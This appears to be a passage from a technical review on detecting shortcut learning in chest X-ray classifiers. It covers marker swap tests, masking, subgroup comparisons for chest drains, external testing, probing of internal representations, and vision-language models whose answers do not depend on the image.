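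Explanation maps can similarly miss a classifier's reliance on a missing marker, because they have nothing to highlight where the marker would be. *What is Missing?* (2026) explains that a map can show the effect of an absent concept only on an image where the concept is present and counts against the prediction. If a classifier treats a missing marker as a sign of pneumonia, this effect can therefore appear only in the pneumonia map of an image that has a marker. Zech published a heatmap that shows something like this, in which the area around the marker lowered the score of a radiograph from a fixed machine. The network may treat a missing marker as a sign of disease, or it may only associate this style of marker with healthier patients. *What is Missing?* also warns that negative areas in such maps can be noise.

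## Which reliance on other site cues lies outside the test?

A swap test compares two versions of the same radiograph, so the effects of whatever they share cancel out. This keeps the patient's lungs from affecting the result, but it also hides any reliance on the rest of the image. If a classifier adds 2 to its pneumonia logit whenever an image has a certain machine's noise, it adds 2 for both versions, and the noise doesn't contribute to the prediction shift. The test also can't detect reliance on contrast processing, image borders, the patient's position, chest drains, or signs of the patient's age or sex.

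A marker can appear on images from one type of machine and not another. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) uses radiographs from PadChest, a public collection from a hospital in Alicante, Spain. The images came from two manufacturers' machines, and those from one manufacturer have an R in the corner. Collapsed lungs appear in 29 of the 34,683 training images with the R and in 219 of the 34,439 from the other manufacturer, an odds ratio of 7.6. A classifier could use the R, the machine's noise or both to pick up this difference.

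Boland and colleagues had found that cues spread over the whole image raise a network's confidence in its predictions at early stages of processing, while small objects raise it later. Pedersen and colleagues measured confidence at successive stages, but the results did not show which kind of cue their network used. Inserting the R marker into the other manufacturer's images would show how much the marker contributes, but not how much the noise does.

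Noise and contrast may matter more than markers. Dack and Dai concluded that their networks recognised a radiograph's dataset mainly from pixel intensity and texture rather than anatomy. Editing a marker changes neither intensity nor texture in the rest of the image.

Testers can edit some of these cues separately, as Xing and colleagues did with the view and Weng and colleagues did with chest drains. They can also easily crop the borders or apply another hospital's contrast curve. A machine's noise is harder to transfer because it depends on the exposure and the patient's build, and changing a patient's apparent age or sex requires redrawing the anatomy. No one has a complete list of cues to test.

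### When a repair moves the reliance

Suppose the team at the invented hospitals A and B covers every token and retrains the classifier. Pneumonia is still nine times as common in Hospital A's images, so recognising the hospital still helps the network predict pneumonia, and the machine's noise may identify the hospital just as well as the token did. The marker test will show no shift whether the network has stopped relying on the hospital's identity or now recognises it by other means.

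Repeating the two-by-two design after the repair can help separate these outcomes. In the earlier example, the two hospitals' images differed by 2.8 on the logit scale, with 1.7 due to the token and 1.1 to everything else. After a successful repair, the token's share would be near zero and the rest still about 1.1. If the rest had grown to 2.8 on the same patients, the reliance would probably have moved to other site cues. The rest could also grow because the repaired network gives more weight to lung findings, which are worse at Hospital A, but then the scores should also spread out more within each hospital.

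A survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), warns that removing known shortcuts can lead models to exploit unknown ones. The direct evidence comes from everyday photographs. Li and colleagues tested a network trained on restyled photographs to reduce its reliance on texture. Adding their Chinese watermark raised its accuracy on cartons by 52 percentage points, compared with 40 for the ordinary network. This 12-point gap amounts to only six images, and the network trained on restyled photographs was also less accurate overall (60.1% against 76.1%), so the comparison is weak evidence by itself.

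A repair can also harm some patients without increasing the reliance on any other cue. Alavi proves this for a simplified model in which the cues are independent among images with the same label. Training that model to ignore one cue can leave the weights of the others unchanged, but the removed cue no longer offsets them. For example, a patient with pneumonia at Hospital A might have a logit of 0.5, made up of 1 from the lungs, 2 from the token and −2.5 from a new machine whose images resemble Hospital B's. Removing the token's contribution lowers the logit to −1.5. At a probability threshold of 0.5, the classifier then misses a pneumonia that it used to detect.

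Alavi found the same effect in photographs of birds with two planted cues, a background and a watermark. Training a network to ignore the background lowered its accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. The training was still worthwhile, because accuracy on the worst-affected group of images rose from 66.5% to 93.4%. In the experiment with eight planted cues, training the network to ignore four of them lowered accuracy by 42 points on images where only the other cues were misleading. Unlike the planted cues, hospital tokens and machine noise are not independent, so real classifiers may have both problems at once.

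### Hiding the lungs

Masking lets a tester check for reliance on a cue without guessing what it is, by hiding the part of the image that should contain the disease and measuring how well a classifier still does. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) applied this to 93,203 frontal radiographs from PadChest. They trained networks on five versions of the images: the whole image, the image with the lungs blacked out along their outline, the image with a rectangle around the lungs blacked out, only the lungs, and only the rectangle.

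Networks trained and tested with the whole rectangle hidden still reached an AUC of at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs and 0.74 for pneumonia. In a sample of images with the lungs or the rectangle hidden, a radiology resident found only 2 of the 35 cases of disease, so the networks were evidently using information that the resident could not use. One of the two cases was an enlarged heart, which remains visible when only the lungs are hidden.

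These results show how much a network can learn from the rest of the image, but not how much an ordinary network relies on it. The more relevant test showed masked images to the network trained on whole ones. Its AUC for fluid was 0.86 with the lungs hidden along their outline and 0.47 with only the lungs visible. These scores don't show that the network ignored the lungs, because two lung shapes on a black background are unlike anything in its training data. The outline may also have stopped above the fluid, in which case the "lungs hidden" images still showed the disease. With the whole rectangle visible, AUC was 0.91, so the network probably needed something beside or between the lungs.

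Masking a rectangle of the radiograph doesn't show which cue the classifier uses, because markers, borders, drains and the patient's build can all remain visible outside it. Some of what remains may be legitimate evidence, since heart failure often causes both an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs.

Cues inside the visible region are a further problem. Keeping only the lungs removes the markers in the corners but leaves the machine's noise in the lungs. Sourget and colleagues note that SHAP, an explanation method that hides patches of the image, may also miss this kind of noise. In their experiment on eye photographs, glaucoma networks did little better than chance with the optic disc hidden, which suggested that they relied on the right region. A network could still use a false cue there. When the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc only in the images with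 glaucoma, the AUC of a network trained on discs alone rose to 1.0, although the size of the disc is not in itself a sign of glaucoma.

### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

A subgroup test compares a classifier's performance on real patients with and without a suspected cue. It doesn't require editing the images, so it avoids seams and generator traces, and it shows which patients the classifier fails. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) used it to study chest drains.

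The training sets contained up to 24,000 CheXpert radiographs, half of which showed a collapsed lung. Each test set had 300 images with a collapsed lung and 300 with neither a collapsed lung nor a drain. The test sets differed only in the share of collapsed-lung images that showed a drain. The table gives the AUC of the networks trained on the most data, and its last column shows the AUC that a rule detecting only drains would achieve.

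| Collapsed lungs with a drain | New CheXpert images | NIH images | Drain detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.847 | 0.811 | 1.00 |
| Half | 0.810 | 0.744 | 0.75 |
| None | 0.767 | 0.655 | 0.50 |

The networks did worst on patients without a drain, as expected if they rely on drains. They still outperformed the drain detector on these patients, so they had also learned something else. Training on six times as many images narrowed the gap only slightly, from 0.104 to 0.080 on CheXpert and from 0.171 to 0.156 on the NIH images.

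Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that the networks used the drains as shortcuts. That is likely, but patients with drains also differ from those without in other ways. They may have had larger lung collapses that were easier to see, or more monitoring wires. Removing the drain from an image while leaving the rest unchanged would separate these explanations, if the edit left no artifacts.

The choice of patients without the disease matters just as much. In the test by Pedersen and colleagues, some patients without a collapsed lung also had drains. AUC was 0.840 among patients with a drain and 0.812 among those without, a gap of only 0.028. This small gap doesn't show that their network relied less on drains, because adding a constant to the score of every patient with a drain would leave the AUC within each group unchanged, as with the two views in Xing and colleagues' experiment. The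 design used by Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues would reveal such an increase because only patients with the disease had drains.

Subgroup tests also depend on accurate labels. Pedersen and colleagues used automatic drain labels for the NIH images without a collapsed lung. They inspected five images and found drains in three that were labelled as having none. Yet 46% of the test images without a collapsed lung were labelled as having a drain, which seems too many. Public collections rarely record a machine's software version or contrast settings, so a tester often cannot form subgroups for those cues.

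### Testing at another hospital

Testing on images from another hospital changes many cues at once, including some nobody has thought of, which makes a drop in performance hard to explain. Besides using different equipment, the new hospital may have patients with milder disease or label its images differently, so even a classifier that used only the lungs could do worse there.

Sourget and colleagues expected networks trained without the lungs to do badly on NIH images, because shortcuts often work only in one dataset. Networks trained with the rectangle hidden had an AUC of only 0.58 for fluid, compared with 0.72 for those trained on whole images. But networks trained on the lungs alone scored 0.53. The low scores of the networks trained on masked images cannot be attributed to shortcuts alone, because the NIH test images were all whole and so differed from the training images in masking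 as well as in hospital.

A classifier can be unsound even if its AUC does not drop at a second hospital, because hospitals share many cues, such as the drains that doctors everywhere use to treat collapsed lungs. In the experiment by Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, the AUC was 0.810 on the mixed CheXpert test set and 0.811 on NIH images in which every collapsed lung had a drain. The AUC was 0.655 on untreated patients from the same hospital, but a tester who happened to collect only treated patients there would have seen no drop.

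External testing is therefore most useful alongside other checks. Comparing patients with and without drains at the new hospital would reveal this weakness, and a swap test on that hospital's images would show whether the marker contributes to a drop in performance. If swapping the marker has no effect there, something else caused the drop.

### Information a model contains and information it uses

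*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information that a model's internal activity encodes from information that the model uses for a task. A model encodes information about the hospital if a second, usually simple, predictor can recover the hospital from that activity. It uses the information if changing it would change the diagnosis. The dataset-source classifiers trained by Rafferty and colleagues are even weaker evidence about a disease classifier, since they show only that the images contain the information.

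Many detection tools measure what information a model contains. In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) ran 13 detection methods on the internal outputs of seven networks for CheXpert radiographs and found signs of the patient's sex, age and race in all seven. But three of the methods also gave a positive result every time on artificial data that contained no shortcut. Of the other ten, between three and five detected sex. Agreement among these methods makes it more likely that the networks contain the information, but most of the methods don't test whether a diagnosis depends on it.

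Shortcut testing investigates that dependence by varying how much information the network contains. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) trained 125 networks to detect fluid around the lungs and predict the patient's age at the same time. They strengthened the age part of the training in some networks and reversed it in others to remove age information. To measure how much age information each network contained, they froze the network and trained a simple age predictor on its internal activity. The average error was 6.4 years for a network trained only to predict age, and 13.6 years for guessing the average age every time. The 125 networks covered the range between these limits.

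Brown and colleagues then measured how much each network's error rates changed with the patient's age. If networks with more age information also have more uneven error rates, age is probably acting as a shortcut. The rank correlation between age information and unevenness was 0.22 on the original data. It rose to 0.67 after they removed images to make patients with fluid an average of 11.2 years older than those without. When they balanced the ages instead, they found no significant correlation.

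The same experiment shows that measuring the information alone isn't enough, because networks with about the same amount of age information can depend on it to very different degrees. Among networks whose age predictions were wrong by 8.5 to 9.5 years, error rates differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age for those trained on the balanced data and 47% for those trained on the skewed data.

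A tester could use the method with the hospital or the machine in place of age, but it requires a recorded attribute and many retrained networks, so a hospital cannot apply it to a finished product. Brown and colleagues say that it detects whether a shortcut is present but does not measure how strong it is. Uneven error rates can also have causes other than a shortcut. In their skin-disease model, performance on acne varied greatly with age, but changing the amount of age information had no significant effect on that variation.

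Their balancing result suggests a fix that doesn't require a list of cues. Balancing the ages made the networks fairer without lowering the AUC (0.883, up from 0.882). If a team made pneumonia equally common in the training images from hospitals A and B, a cue that revealed only the hospital would no longer predict pneumonia, whether it was a token, a border or machine noise. But the team would have to discard or reweight many images, and cues that distinguish the wards from the emergency department could still predict pneumonia within each hospital.

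Fel and colleagues froze a network already trained to describe radiographs, then trained a simple final layer to detect collapsed lungs in CheXpert images. In one training set, every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and nobody else did. The researchers then measured accuracy separately for the four combinations of collapsed lung and drain, each present or absent. Accuracy in the worst group was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% when they trained the final layer on balanced data. The frozen network produced the same internal description of each image both times, so only the final layer's use of the information about drains differed.

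Fel and colleagues also penalized the final layer for using drain information, which closed most of the gap. In another version, a language model picked out the network's internal features that seemed unrelated to the disease, without any drain labels. Besides drains, it found heart-monitor leads, image borders, and printed text with side markers. Some penalties based on its choices matched or exceeded the balanced result. The method is promising for finding cues that a marker test would miss, but each group had only 25 test patients, and random guessing would have averaged 50% in every group.

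### Answers that don't depend on the image

A model can also pass a marker test because it does not use the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* tested eight systems, six of which received radiographs, on yes-or-no questions. One of the six, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered Yes whenever it gave an answer. Marker edits could not flip its answers, so it would pass with a flip rate of zero.

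Ordinary accuracy can hide this. LLaVA-Med-7B was right on 59.7% of questions about whether a finding was present, because the correct answer was Yes for about 60% of them. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 50%, no better than guessing. On a set of questions in which the finding was always present, a language model given only the text scored 91.8%, higher than the three systems given both the image and the question.

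To provide the missing control, the researchers replaced the whole radiograph with another patient's, which had either the same label for the finding or the opposite one. Four systems changed 48 to 60% of their correct answers when the label was opposite and 18 to 26% when it was the same, so their answers depended partly on the disease in the image. LLaVA-Med-7B changed none in either case. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% when the label was opposite and 13.6% when it was the same, which suggests that it responded to the change of image but not to the disease.

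A tester should run this control before interpreting a low flip rate from a marker edit. Even the four systems that used the image kept about half of their correct answers when the new radiograph called for the opposite answer. A marker that flips 5% of a system's answers has a small effect if a new radiograph flips 60%, but a large one if a new radiograph flips only 15%. The probability of Yes may vary even when a system always answers Yes, so a tester with access to that probability should also measure its shift.
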